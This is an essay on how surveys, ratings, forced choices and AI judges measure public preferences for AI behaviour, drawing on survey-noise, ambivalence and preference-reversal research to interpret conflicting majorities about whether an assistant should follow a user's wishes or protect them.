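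Later studies have tested parts of this result on newer models and other material. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used four open AI models as judges. They rewrote the answer that a judge had liked less to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge then switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing the two, but in only 9% when scoring them separately. This supports the finding that format matters, at least for AI judges, and suggests that irrelevant style differences carry more weight in comparisons.

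Ratings may be this stable partly because they are less sensitive to small differences. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues gave the judges pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. The judges gave both answers the same score 85% to 93% of the time when rating them, but declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time when comparing them. Identical scores were correct here because the answers were equally good by design. But if one answer were slightly better, giving both the same score would hide a real difference.

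Human annotators in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) agreed with each other somewhat more when comparing images than when rating them. On 612 pairs of images, agreement was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings converted into comparisons, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This doesn't conflict with the results for AI judges, because high agreement doesn't prove that a format measures quality well. Annotators can also agree because they are all misled by the same confident tone.

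### Choices and written instructions

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people put into words, and revealed preferences, which researchers infer from choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested which kind gives an AI system more information about what a person wants. They had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a sure payment and a gamble on a larger one, and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The researchers gave one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the person's choices and another copy the written instructions. Each copy then predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs. Some of the AI's decisions could determine the participants' bonuses.

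The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the instructions 71%, compared with 65% for Claude with no information about the person. Just two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder or trickier questions. Two choices from easy questions raised accuracy only to 68%.

People seem to have left useful information out of their instructions. When Claude wrote a description of each person based on the 13 choices, a copy of Claude using that description was right 73% of the time. So a written statement can convey almost everything the choices reveal, but most people do not write one that complete.

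The gap was largest among people whose choices violated expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Suppose someone prefers a sure payment to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefers a 20% chance of the larger payment to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second question only divides both chances by four, so under the theory the person should not switch. The experiment tested for similar switches four times. For each switch, predictions from instructions were 4.1 points less accurate and predictions from choices were 2.6 points less accurate. Among people who never switched, the two methods did about equally well.

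Ellis and Huang studied predictions about individuals rather than majorities. In 25% of cases, Claude made opposite predictions depending on whether it used the instructions or the earlier choices. In those cases, the format would determine what an AI agent did on the person's behalf.

The experiment may have favored choices, because the test also consisted of choices between lotteries. Bansal and colleagues saw a similar effect when the model trained on comparisons did better on a test that used comparisons. Lotteries are also much simpler than the values in a specification. Developers cannot solve the problem by asking people which method suits them. Among people for whom one copy was more accurate than the other, 56% picked the more accurate one, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing.

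### What people want from chatbots

Two recent studies asked people what they want from AI systems such as chatbots, and neither made them choose between values. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,756 people in the United States and 1,800 in Germany in March 2024. Respondents rated how important four features were to them when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). These were the averages:

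| Feature | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reducing bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Support falls as the goal moves from accuracy and safety to shaping people's values, but every average stays above the midpoint of 4 because respondents never had to give up one feature for another. The ratings don't show what a chatbot should do when an accurate answer would be dangerous. Americans rated accuracy above safety on average, but someone could give those ratings and still want a chatbot to refuse to explain how to make a poison.

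Ratings can leave people's reasons unclear. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected strong supporters of free speech to be more critical of reducing bias in AI output. Instead, these people rated bias reduction slightly more important than others did, and they rated safety higher too. The researchers suggest that people may not see AI output as speech in the usual sense. It is also possible that respondents value both free speech and safety, and that the survey gave them no reason to weigh one against the other. A forced-choice item would help to tell these explanations apart.

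The question was also about what people look for as customers. The surveys on self-driving cars show why a company should be careful about turning such answers into rules for everyone.

A different approach is to let people write the rules themselves. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed 1,500 answers from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Participants described in two to five sentences how an AI model should always behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, while most other values came up in fewer than a quarter.

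Support for most values seems much lower than in the US-German survey, where importance ratings were high, but much of the difference probably comes from the format. The answers averaged 40 words, and people who did not mention safety may still want it, just as people who left a slowdown out of their top three measures may still support one. The percentages are also approximate, because two people who sorted the same answers into categories agreed only moderately.

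Open-ended answers can reveal disagreements that importance ratings miss. Participants were divided over whether chatbots should seem human and over guardrails, the limits developers put on what a model will say. People who asked for truthfulness also meant different things by it. Some wanted claims backed by sources, some wanted expert opinions, and some wanted the model to include unpopular views. A company that consults the public about its models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, could find strong support for "truthfulness" and still not know which of these meanings to write into its specification.

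Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also found that participants often separated what an AI model should do by default from what it should do on request. Neither question in the assistant example allows for this distinction. Someone might want the assistant to protect users by default, but to follow their wishes if they insist after a warning. That person could agree with the statement about the user's wishes and still choose protection when forced to pick. If enough people thought this way, the company would get its two opposite majorities even though most of the public wanted the same rule.

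## The case that the contradiction is noise

People often answer the same survey question differently the second time, even if nothing relevant has changed. If the answers behind two opposite majorities are partly random, a company that interprets them may be finding meaning in chance. In that case, the company should measure opinion better before looking for a rule that respects both results.

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about where the randomness comes from. Some think many respondents have no opinion to report. Others think people have stable opinions that single survey questions measure badly.

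### Missing opinions or bad questions

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), by the political scientist Philip Converse, made the best-known case that many survey respondents have no real opinion on the questions they answer. Converse used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. From congressional voting records, he estimated that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

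Converse had evidence that changes of mind were not the main reason people's answers varied between interviews. Answers from the first interview predicted answers in the third just as well as answers from the second did. If opinions had drifted gradually, the second interview should have been the better predictor. He argued that the only plausible pattern that fits these results is one in which some people have firm opinions that never change and everyone else answers at random. This pattern fit the data almost perfectly on a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. It fit the other questions slightly less well, which he attributed to a small third group who had changed their minds.

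Researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a non-attitude. Converse's model implies that non-attitudes are very common. If people who answer at random are equally likely to pick either side, half of them will switch between two interviews. For 7 people in 20 to switch, 14 in 20, or 70%, would have to be answering at random. The true figure would be somewhat lower, since some of the people who switched had real reasons for changing their answer.

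Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, instead attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions and answer categories, after estimating how much that vagueness would make answers vary. Someone with a steady, moderate view might answer a vague question either way, depending on how they read it that day. Achen also pointed out that Converse had to revise his questions for members of Congress, because the questions were hard to answer when worded so simplistically.

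Converse anticipated part of this objection. People who brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the standard questions about it. He argued that the wording can't be the whole problem if the same question works well for people who care about the subject.

If single questions are unreliable, researchers can average several questions on the same subject. If each answer reflects a stable opinion plus an independent random error, the errors partly cancel out, and averaging four questions cuts the error variance to a quarter of that for one question. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) used this method in *The Strength of Issues* and argued that most of the public has stable opinions, at least on broad areas of policy. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* reached a similar conclusion with a more elaborate statistical model and surveys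 from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s.

However, averaging reduces randomness from any source, so a stable average doesn't show whether the randomness came from the questions or the respondents. Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (2019), made this objection and looked for a better test. They used a survey of Americans who were interviewed in 1972 and again in 1976, and averaged each person's answers to four economic policy questions. The correlation between the two years, where 1 would mean perfect stability, was 0.61 for the average and 0.43 for a typical single question.

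Freeder and colleagues then sorted respondents by whether they knew where the presidential candidates stood on the same four issues. The correlation was 0.88 among those who placed the candidates correctly on every issue, but only 0.36 among those who got none right, even with all four questions averaged. If bad questions were the main problem, averaging should have helped both groups. Freeder and colleagues concluded that only about 20% to 40% of Americans have stable views on many policy issues.

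People may have settled opinions partly because they have adopted their party's position. The parties offer little guidance on whether an AI assistant should overrule its user, so opinions on that question may be even less settled than opinions on taxes.

### Asking the same question twice in one survey

In *A Theory of Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) complained that "measurement error" had become little more than another name for unexplained variation. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) tried to explain that variation using 59 surveys, and they argue that neither missing opinions nor bad questions account for most of it.

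Earlier researchers usually waited months or years before repeating a question. This gave people time to change their minds, and those who dropped out may have been less consistent than those who stayed. Jenke and King repeated the question within the same survey. In most of their surveys, respondents saw a table describing two invented political candidates, with details such as party, age and education, and chose one. They then chose between other pairs of candidates in the same way before seeing the first pair again, usually with their positions swapped.

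*Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi, King and colleagues, 2026) used the same repeated-question design with 9,472 people, and none of them mentioned seeing a question twice.

Across 53 of the surveys, an average of 23.0% of respondents changed their answer. If everyone had answered by flipping a coin, 50% would have changed. Jenke and King also examined a 1948 survey that asked people twice, a month apart, how they would vote. Because some people dropped out, Jenke and King could determine only that between 11% and 33% had changed their answer, but this range suggests that decades of better survey design have done little to reduce instability.

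An experiment tested the effect of wording with four questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Random groups of respondents got either the original wording or a version revised to follow best practice. With the revised wording, instability rose slightly for two questions and fell by slightly more for the other two, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

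Another experiment tested Zaller and Feldman's theory that people answer from whatever considerations are on their minds. Some respondents saw the same prime before both the original question and its repeat, such as a prompt suggesting that voters should prefer candidates of a certain age. If answers change because people have different things in mind each time, seeing the same prompt twice should make their answers more consistent.

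The prompts did not make a significant difference to instability. *Supplementary Appendix* (Jenke and King, 2026) shows that they did influence people's choices. The age prompt moved the first choice by 11 points, and the gender prompt moved the repeated choice by 11 points. But the experiment had only 1,037 participants in five groups, so it could easily have missed a change in instability of several points.

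Jenke and King call their explanation "intrinsic human stochasticity", meaning randomness in people rather than in the questionnaire. They compare it to scanning the same patient twice. Even a perfect scanner would produce two different images, because the heart beats and the lungs move.

The researchers tested whether people answer randomly even when they know which option is better. They told respondents only that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, then asked them to vote in races for four offices. Anyone trying to pick the better candidate as often as possible should choose A every time. In eight experiments like this one, 45% to 66% of respondents mixed their choices instead.

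Psychologists call this probability matching: choosing an option about as often as it is likely to be right. Someone who is 70% sure which option is better, and so picks it 70% of the time, will be right in only 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% if they always picked it. But some respondents may have split their votes deliberately, as a hedge, and those splits would not be random.

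The choices between invented candidates are better evidence. About 20% of respondents changed their answer even when the candidates differed in all six of the characteristics shown, which makes it less likely that people switched only because the candidates were similar and they barely cared which one won.

"Intrinsic" still seems a strong word for something that varies so much with the circumstances. About half of the people given only two seconds to answer changed their answer the second time, compared with 26% of those given six seconds. People who said they were very preoccupied before the survey were 13 percentage points more likely to change their answer than those who said they were not preoccupied at all. Almost nobody changed their answer to a question about their gender, while 53% did so on a long question about environmental regulation with a seven-point scale. With seven possible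 answers, pure guessing would produce changes more than 50% of the time. Jenke and King accept that researchers can reduce the randomness, but argue that they can't eliminate it.

The 23% figure is probably too high for short questions like those in the assistant example. When Clayton and colleagues repeated three ordinary survey questions after about a week, 87% to 97% of respondents gave the same answer, compared with 79.5% for choices between candidates.

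### Why balanced errors cannot reverse a majority

Even if 23% is right, this kind of noise can't explain two opposite majorities. Suppose a share *p* of the public truly holds a position, and each person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. The people who say they hold the position are those who hold it and answer correctly, plus those who don't hold it and answer wrongly:

observed share = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + *p*(1 − 2*e*).

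Subtracting one half from both sides gives

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2*e*)(*p* − ½).

If people are right more often than wrong, *e* is below one half, so 1 − 2*e* is positive and at most 1. The observed share is therefore on the same side of one half as the true share, but usually closer to one half. Random errors make a majority look smaller than it is, but they can't turn it into a minority.

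Clayton and colleagues use the same formula to correct survey results. They first work out *e* from instability. A person changes their answer when exactly one of their two answers is wrong, which happens with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Setting this equal to 0.23 gives an *e* of about 0.13, so roughly one answer in eight is wrong. The corrected share is then

(observed share − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*).

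Clayton and colleagues developed this method for choices between detailed profiles, but its algebra works for any question with two possible answers. If both items in the assistant example had 23% instability, the true share agreeing with the statement would be about 74% instead of 68%, and the true share choosing the user's wishes over protection would be about 39% instead of 42%.

Converse's model gives an even larger correction. If 23% of people change their answer because they are guessing, then 46% must be guessing, since only half of guessers switch. Guessers would add 23 points to each side of each question. Removing them leaves 54 people in every 100 with real opinions, of whom 45 agree with the statement and 19 choose the user's wishes.

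| | Agree with following the user's wishes | Choose the user's wishes over protection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey result | 68% | 42% | 26 points |
| Corrected for occasional errors by everyone | 74% | 39% | 35 points |
| Corrected for people with no opinion | 83% | 35% | 48 points |

Correcting for noise makes the contradiction larger in both cases. If the items are only as stable as the least stable of the three ordinary questions, the correction is smaller (71% and 41%) but still makes the contradiction larger.

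These calculations assume that everyone is equally likely to make an error, that errors are equally common in both directions, and that a person's two errors are independent. The last assumption matters only for estimating *e*. If people tend to repeat their mistakes, the true error rate is higher than the estimate based on instability, and the real gap is even wider.

The calculation also explains how Jenke and King could find that wording had little effect on instability, even though other researchers have found that it changes majorities. Jenke and King compared each person's two answers to the same wording. As they point out, adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion might make many more people give anti-abortion answers, but it would do so both times, so people wouldn't necessarily become less consistent.

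### When noise can reverse a majority

In a small sample, chance can reverse a narrow majority, and random errors make this more likely by bringing the expected result closer to half. Suppose 54% of the public supports a rule and a company surveys 500 people. If everyone answers correctly, the survey has about a 4% chance of showing less than half in favor. With an error rate of 13%, the chance rises to about 9%.

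Noise may therefore have helped produce the reversal about age in the self-driving car study with only 102 participants. It can't plausibly explain the assistant example if 1,000 people answered each item. If opinion were evenly split, a result of 58% or higher would occur by chance less than once in a million surveys of that size.

A second exception arises when people on one side are less sure of their views. Suppose 55% of the public mildly favors following the user's wishes and gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, while 45% firmly favors protection and does so only 3% of the time. A survey would show just 45% favoring the user's wishes. This concern is realistic because the people who compared the same AI answers again after three days were less consistent when their first preference had been slight.

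Differences between groups can have a similar effect, but probably a modest one. Jenke and King found that instability was 11 points (40%) lower among people over 60 than among those aged 18 to 25. That implies error rates of roughly 9% for the older group and 16% for the younger. Even if a question split the public perfectly by age, with one side as error-prone as the youngest group and the other as reliable as the oldest, errors could reverse only a majority smaller than about 55%.

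Errors can also lean one way because of the question itself, for example if people tend to agree with any statement they hear. If this explains the assistant example and the forced choice is accurate, only 42% of people truly want the assistant to follow the user's wishes. For 68% to agree with the statement, about 45% of everyone else would have to agree by mistake, with nobody making the opposite mistake. An error that large and one-sided is a fault in the question rather than random noise.

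Repeating the question won't necessarily reveal such a lean. Suppose 45% of people truly agree with a statement. If 5% of them disagree by mistake and 22% of the others agree by mistake, the survey will show 55% agreement and 23% instability. That instability matches the average in Jenke and King's surveys, so it wouldn't alert researchers to the false majority.

### What a company can do about noise

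Jenke and King recommend that researchers repeat their most important question in the same survey. For a company writing a specification, this would be an easy way to find out how reliable an answer is. If 40% of respondents change their answers within minutes about whether an assistant should refuse a risky transfer, the company shouldn't present the result as a considered public view. Jenke and King also recommend simpler questions, and suggest using average response time to measure how difficult a question is.

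Averaging several questions helps if they differ only in their random errors. It doesn't help with a contradiction between formats, because the number of questions the company asks in each format can then decide which side has the majority. With three rating items like the one in the assistant example and one forced choice, average support for following the user's wishes would be 61.5%. With one rating item and three forced choices, it would be 48.5%.

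Averaging can also hide the detail a specification needs. A set of questions about privacy, money and medical advice might reliably measure how much someone generally wants AI systems to defer to users, but it wouldn't show whether they want an assistant to move all of a user's retirement savings into one stock.

A company could instead discard unreliable respondents. Jenke and King suggest identifying them by how preoccupied they say they are and how quickly they answer a few warm-up questions. They advise against the usual attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, partly because pass rates range from about 30% to nearly 100% depending on the check.

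But about a third of Jenke and King's respondents said they were very or fairly preoccupied. Young people reported this more often than older people, and Jenke and King cite research suggesting that poverty keeps people preoccupied with money. A company that removed all these people could no longer say it had consulted the whole public, and it might leave out the users who most need protection from a bad financial decision. Jenke and King say researchers who filter respondents should either state whom the results now describe or represent the people they removed in another way, such as by surveying more people from the same groups.

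Discarding only the people who change their answers has a different weakness, which Converse recognized. Some people who guess will give the same answer each time by luck. If 46% of respondents are guessing, half of them will give the same answer when asked again, and they will make up about 30% of those who remain. Guessers will still make up about 18% after the question is asked a third time.

Consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate either. To check whether bots had contaminated their data, Jenke and King had Claude simulate 1,500 respondents. The simulated respondents gave much more stable answers than people did. A company that replaced human respondents with simulated ones would see less noise, but this wouldn't show it had learned what the public wants.

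Discarding unstable answers would not remove the contradiction in the assistant example either. If everyone makes occasional errors at the rate Jenke and King's surveys imply, about 73% of the people who answered the rating item the same way twice would agree that the assistant should follow the user's wishes, and about 60% of those who answered the forced choice the same way twice would still choose protection.

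## The case that people hold both values

Someone can want an AI assistant to respect her decisions and also want it to stop her from ruining herself. If this kind of ambivalence is common, two opposite majorities may both be sincere. Balanced random errors can't turn a majority into a minority, but ambivalence can, because people may think of their reasons for one side when they answer one question and their reasons for the other side when they answer the next.

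### How a question brings reasons to mind

Zaller and Feldman use the word "consideration" for any reason to favor one side of an issue. Their theory assumes that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues, and that people answer a survey question by averaging the ones that come to mind. Which ones come to mind depends partly on chance, but people are more likely to think of something they have thought about recently, including anything mentioned in the question.

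An opinion formed this way is a constructed preference, meaning that the respondent puts it together while answering instead of recalling a finished opinion. The answer still has meaning, because the respondent held most of the reasons for it before the interview.

Zaller and Feldman describe a teacher who gave two interviews a month apart. In the first, the teacher emphatically wanted more government services and spending because schools were in crisis. In the second, the teacher wanted spending cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher showed no sign of doubt either time.

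The theory can also explain the Cold War experiment on Communist reporters. Only 37% of Americans would admit these reporters when asked about them first, but 73% would after being asked about American reporters in Russia. The question about American reporters presumably made people think about fairness, and that was enough to reverse the majority.

Some simple arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a respondent draws three considerations at random and gives the answer that at least two of them support. If a share *p* of the accessible considerations favor user autonomy (letting users decide for themselves), the probability of an answer in favor of autonomy is

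*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

When *p* is 0.6, the probability is 0.216 + 0.432, or about 65%. If the question mentions harm and the share of accessible reasons favoring autonomy drops to 35%, the probability falls to about 28%, even though the respondent still holds the same reasons.

The assistant example would need a smaller shift than this. If everyone had the same mix of considerations, the share that came to mind in favor of the user's wishes would have to be 62% to produce the 68% agreement with the rating item, and 45% to produce the 42% who chose the user's wishes. But then about 44% of respondents would change their answer if the company repeated the rating item, nearly twice the average in Jenke and King's surveys. So people probably differ in how mixed their considerations are.

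A more realistic public might contain 30% who always favor the user's wishes, 20% who always favor protection, and 50% who are ambivalent. To match the company's results, 76% of the ambivalent people would have to side with the user's wishes on the rating item, but only 24% on the forced choice. About 18% of all respondents would then change their answer if the company repeated either item, which is believable. About 29% would agree with the statement and then choose protection, while only 3% would do the reverse. If answers to the two items differed only because of equally common random errors, these two groups would be about the same size.

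### The reasons people give

Zaller and Feldman tested their theory with a 1987 pilot survey for the American National Election Studies. Interviewers spoke to 457 people in May and 360 in June. The questions were about guaranteed jobs, the level of government services, and aid to Black Americans. Half of the respondents answered each question and then told the interviewer what had gone through their minds. The other half said what each side of the issue brought to mind before they answered. Coders then judged which side each remark favored.

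Between 36% and 48% of the people who explained their answers afterward showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue, compared with about 75% of those who had to stop and think first. Zaller and Feldman think the lower figures understate ambivalence, because people explaining an answer will mostly mention the reasons for it. The 75% may be too high, because interviewers had prompted these respondents to talk about both sides, and someone can admit that some people need help without being torn about guaranteed jobs.

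People with mixed reasons also gave less stable answers. Among respondents who explained their answers afterward, 87% to 96% of those whose remarks all favored one side took the same side in both interviews. Only 50% to 59% of those whose remarks were evenly divided did so, although there were no more than 11 such people for any question.

These figures combine remarks from both interviews. Zaller and Feldman found that conflict among a person's remarks in a single interview barely predicted whether the answer would change. Like the teacher, many people seem unaware of their ambivalence because they think of only one side at a time. A company therefore can't reliably identify ambivalent respondents by asking them once whether they feel torn.

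One prediction that failed was that people who think of more considerations would give more consistent answers, because a larger sample is a better guide to their overall balance of reasons. In the example above, someone 60% of whose considerations favor autonomy would give that answer 73% of the time after drawing nine considerations, compared with 65% after drawing three. But the people who had to stop and think were no more consistent from May to June, and those among them who knew little about politics seemed less consistent. On guaranteed jobs, the correlation between the May and June answers of people who knew little about politics was 0.45 for those who had to stop and think and 0.68 for those who answered first.

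The comparison was not entirely fair, because people who answered first were allowed to say they had no interest in the issue, and many of the least informed did, while the others were not explicitly given that option. But Zaller and Feldman also cite experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues, in which explaining an attitude made people's reports of it less reliable. Wilson suggests this happens because people focus on the reasons they can put into words and neglect their feelings.

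### How researchers measure ambivalence

An ordinary scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support" can't separate ambivalence from indifference. A person with strong reasons on both sides may choose the middle answer, and so may a person who doesn't care. Psychologists therefore often measure positive and negative reactions separately and then combine them. Priester and Petty (1996), in *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence*, compare several ways to do this, including an index by Megan Thompson, Mark Zanna and Dale Griffin:

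ambivalence = (*P* + *N*)/2 − |*P* − *N*|,

where *P* is the strength of the positive reactions and *N* the strength of the negative ones. The score rises when reactions on both sides are strong, and falls when one side is much stronger than the other.

Suppose respondents rate, from 0 to 6, how much they like the idea of an assistant that always follows the user's wishes and, separately, how much the idea worries them. Someone who answers 5 and 4 gets a score of 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. Someone who answers 5 and 1 gets 3 − 4 = −1. Both like the idea equally, but a question that mentions harm is more likely to change the first person's answer.

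A person who answers 0 to both questions scores 0 on the index, which is higher than the −1 for someone with a fairly clear opinion. A company that used the index alone could mistake people with no opinion for ambivalent ones, so it should also check whether *P* and *N* are both well above zero.

The index is only loosely related to how torn people say they feel. Priester and Petty report a correlation of 0.40, which means the index accounts for about 16% of the variation in reported feelings. They report correlations of 0.21 to 0.37 for three other formulas. Their own studies suggest that the first few conflicting reactions add the most ambivalence, and that once there are enough of them, extra reactions on the stronger side no longer reduce it.

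### Torn or unsure

People can also hesitate because they don't know enough. Alvarez and Brehm (1997), in *Are Americans Ambivalent Towards Racial Policies?*, distinguish this uncertainty from ambivalence, which they say comes from choosing between things that people can't measure on a common scale. More information can reduce uncertainty but can't remove ambivalence.

Two people might have different reasons for hesitating over whether the assistant should transfer the user's retirement savings. The first is uncertain because she doesn't know how often the assistant is right about bad investments or whether the user could reverse the transfer, and she might form an opinion if she learned these facts. The second already knows them and still thinks that respecting the user and protecting the user both matter. Learning more about investments won't help him decide which matters more.

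To tell ambivalence from uncertainty in survey data, Alvarez and Brehm used a statistical model that estimates both which side a person is likely to take and how variable the person's answer is. They concluded that the variability in answers about racial policy came from uncertainty, not ambivalence. Their book *Hard Choices, Easy Answers* (2002) extends the work to other issues and describes Americans as ambivalent about abortion and euthanasia, but most often as uncertain, meaning that they know what they value but not how to apply it to a political choice.

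These results are a problem for Zaller and Feldman, because one of their three questions was about aid to Black Americans. The other two were about the scope of government, where Alvarez and Brehm call people "equivocal", which they distinguish from ambivalent. Remarks on both sides of a question may therefore be weak evidence of real conflict. Still, questions about when an AI assistant should overrule its user seem closer to euthanasia than to most government programs, because they also set a person's right to decide against the wish to protect that person. But people have had far less time to think about AI assistants, so many are probably also uncertain.

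### Why choosing and rating can give different answers

If people construct their preferences while answering, different kinds of questions could lead them to weigh the same facts differently. The best-known demonstration is *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), in which Lichtenstein and Slovic asked students about pairs of bets. One bet offered good odds and the other a large prize. For example, one bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the other had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets pay almost the same on average.

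The students first chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. Later, they put a price on each bet separately. Anyone who prefers a bet should also value it more highly, but the results often showed the opposite:

| Experiment | Choices favoring the bet with better odds | Pairs where the bet with the larger prize got the higher price |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets, selling prices | 51% | 88% |
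| 66 students, imaginary bets, buying prices | 53% | 61% |
| 14 students, real payoffs, selling prices | 57% | 70% |

All three experiments produced opposite majorities if we count decisions rather than people. In the first, 127 of the 173 students reversed themselves every time they chose the bet with better odds. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% never made it. Students expressed equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them, so indifference doesn't explain the results. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the results of the experiment with real payoffs either, because the experimenter reminded the students of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider before giving a final one.

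After the experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen the bet with better odds three times and then put a higher price on the other bet three times. He said he was satisfied with both his choices and his prices. Their later paper, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, reports similar reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting it downward. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so the prize influences them less. They can reverse their preferences in this way without feeling torn. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people construct preferences than that they have deep conflicts between values.

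Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), found a pattern closer to the conflict between autonomy and protection. In one problem, a road safety program would limit casualties to 500 at a cost of $55 million, while another would limit them to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds of participants chose the program that prevented more casualties. Other participants saw the programs with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the two equally attractive. Someone who filled in $40 million for the more effective program, for instance, should reject it at $55 million. Only 4% gave a figure that implied a preference for the more effective program.

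This is the prominence effect, in which people give the more important attribute extra weight when they choose. Someone who has to pick one program can justify the choice by saying that safety matters more than money, but someone who has to fill in a cost must decide how much more it matters. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extended the result to other tasks and found that answers on rating scales fell between those from choices and those from matching tasks such as filling in a cost.

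If most people consider protection from harm more important than having their wishes followed, a forced choice could exaggerate how much autonomy they would give up for it. They might choose protection every time, even if they would accept a small risk of harm to avoid an assistant that constantly overrules them. The comparison with the assistant example is imperfect because people in these experiments saw both attributes when they judged the options, while the company's rating item contains no reference to harm. The prominence effect might explain why so many people chose protection, but considerations theory better explains why so many agreed with the statement about following the user's wishes.

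### Trade-offs people refuse to make

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied questions that people object to answering. In what he calls a taboo trade-off, someone weighs a sacred value, such as a child's life, against an ordinary one, such as money. In an experiment that Tetlock and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. They thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he then saved the boy. When he had to make what Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off, choosing between two children, they thought better of him if he took a long time.

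A forced choice involving a taboo trade-off may mostly measure outrage. If a company asked whether an assistant should protect children or increase revenue, nearly everyone would choose the children, but the company still wouldn't know how many blocked harmless conversations people would accept from its safeguards.

A person who refuses to weigh money against a life is not ambivalent, because they feel no pull toward the money. The assistant example is closer to a tragic trade-off, since many people care deeply about both autonomy and protection. But a small change of wording could make it look like a taboo one. If the question said the company wanted to follow users' wishes to keep them paying, more people would probably choose protection, even if the assistant behaved the same way.

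### Hope and concern about AI in the same person

*What 81,000 people want from AI*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, is the largest study of mixed feelings about AI. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview conducted by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude also sorted the answers into categories. Anthropic concluded that hope and alarm existed together in the same person, rather than dividing people into optimists and pessimists.

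The researchers looked at five pairs of benefits and harms, such as learning from AI and losing the ability to think for oneself. Both sides of a pair came up in the same interview between 1.6 and 3.0 times as often as they would by chance. The link was strongest for emotional support and the fear of becoming dependent on it, and weakest for economic opportunity and the fear of losing work.

Even the strongest link involves few people. Anthropic reports that 16% mentioned emotional support as a benefit, 12% mentioned dependence as a harm, and 22% mentioned at least one, so about 6% mentioned both (16 + 12 − 22 = 6). That is a large share of those who valued the support, over a third, but it doesn't show that most people are torn about it. People who use AI for emotional support may also have more to say about the subject, both good and bad.

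Almost everyone named something they wanted from AI, and only about 11% had no concerns. But most pairs of a hope and a concern don't conflict. Someone can want help with email and worry about deepfakes, and a company could try to address both.

Two of the concerns bear on how far an assistant should defer to its user. About 12% of people worried that AI was too restricted or paternalistic, and 11% that it was too agreeable and failed to challenge them. The published totals don't show how many people had both worries. This matters because a company would need different rules for opposing groups of users than for users who each have both worries.

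The interviews also have clear limits as evidence about the public. All participants already used Claude, and the interviewer asked about hopes before asking what could go wrong, which may have encouraged people to present two sides. Anthropic replies that question order would have affected all five pairs about equally, whereas the links varied in strength. This is a reasonable argument that order isn't the whole explanation, but some subjects may also lend themselves more naturally to a second side.

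Surveys of Americans suggest mixed feelings are also common beyond Claude's users. Fathom found that 35% felt both ways about AI. In Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026), 1,087 adults answered open-ended questions aloud, and the firm classified 33% as "concerned but mixed", the largest group. One man called AI "scary and intriguing at the same time".

Slingshot Strategies also found a reversal that fits considerations theory. Respondents leaned against AI in warfare when asked about it generally, but more supported than opposed using AI to process targeting data in Iran. They also distinguished between AI that analyzes information and AI that makes decisions. The specific question may have brought to mind benefits they hadn't considered, such as fewer American deaths. But it also described a narrower use of AI, so some people could have given both answers without any ambivalence.

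### Writing a rule for people who want both

Zaller and Feldman recommend reading a poll result as a balance of considerations rather than a count of people with fixed opinions. If ambivalence explains the company's two majorities, the 68% and the 58% describe the same public, first when it is thinking about users' wishes and then when it is also thinking about harm. In that case, the specification should keep both values and state when each takes priority over the other.

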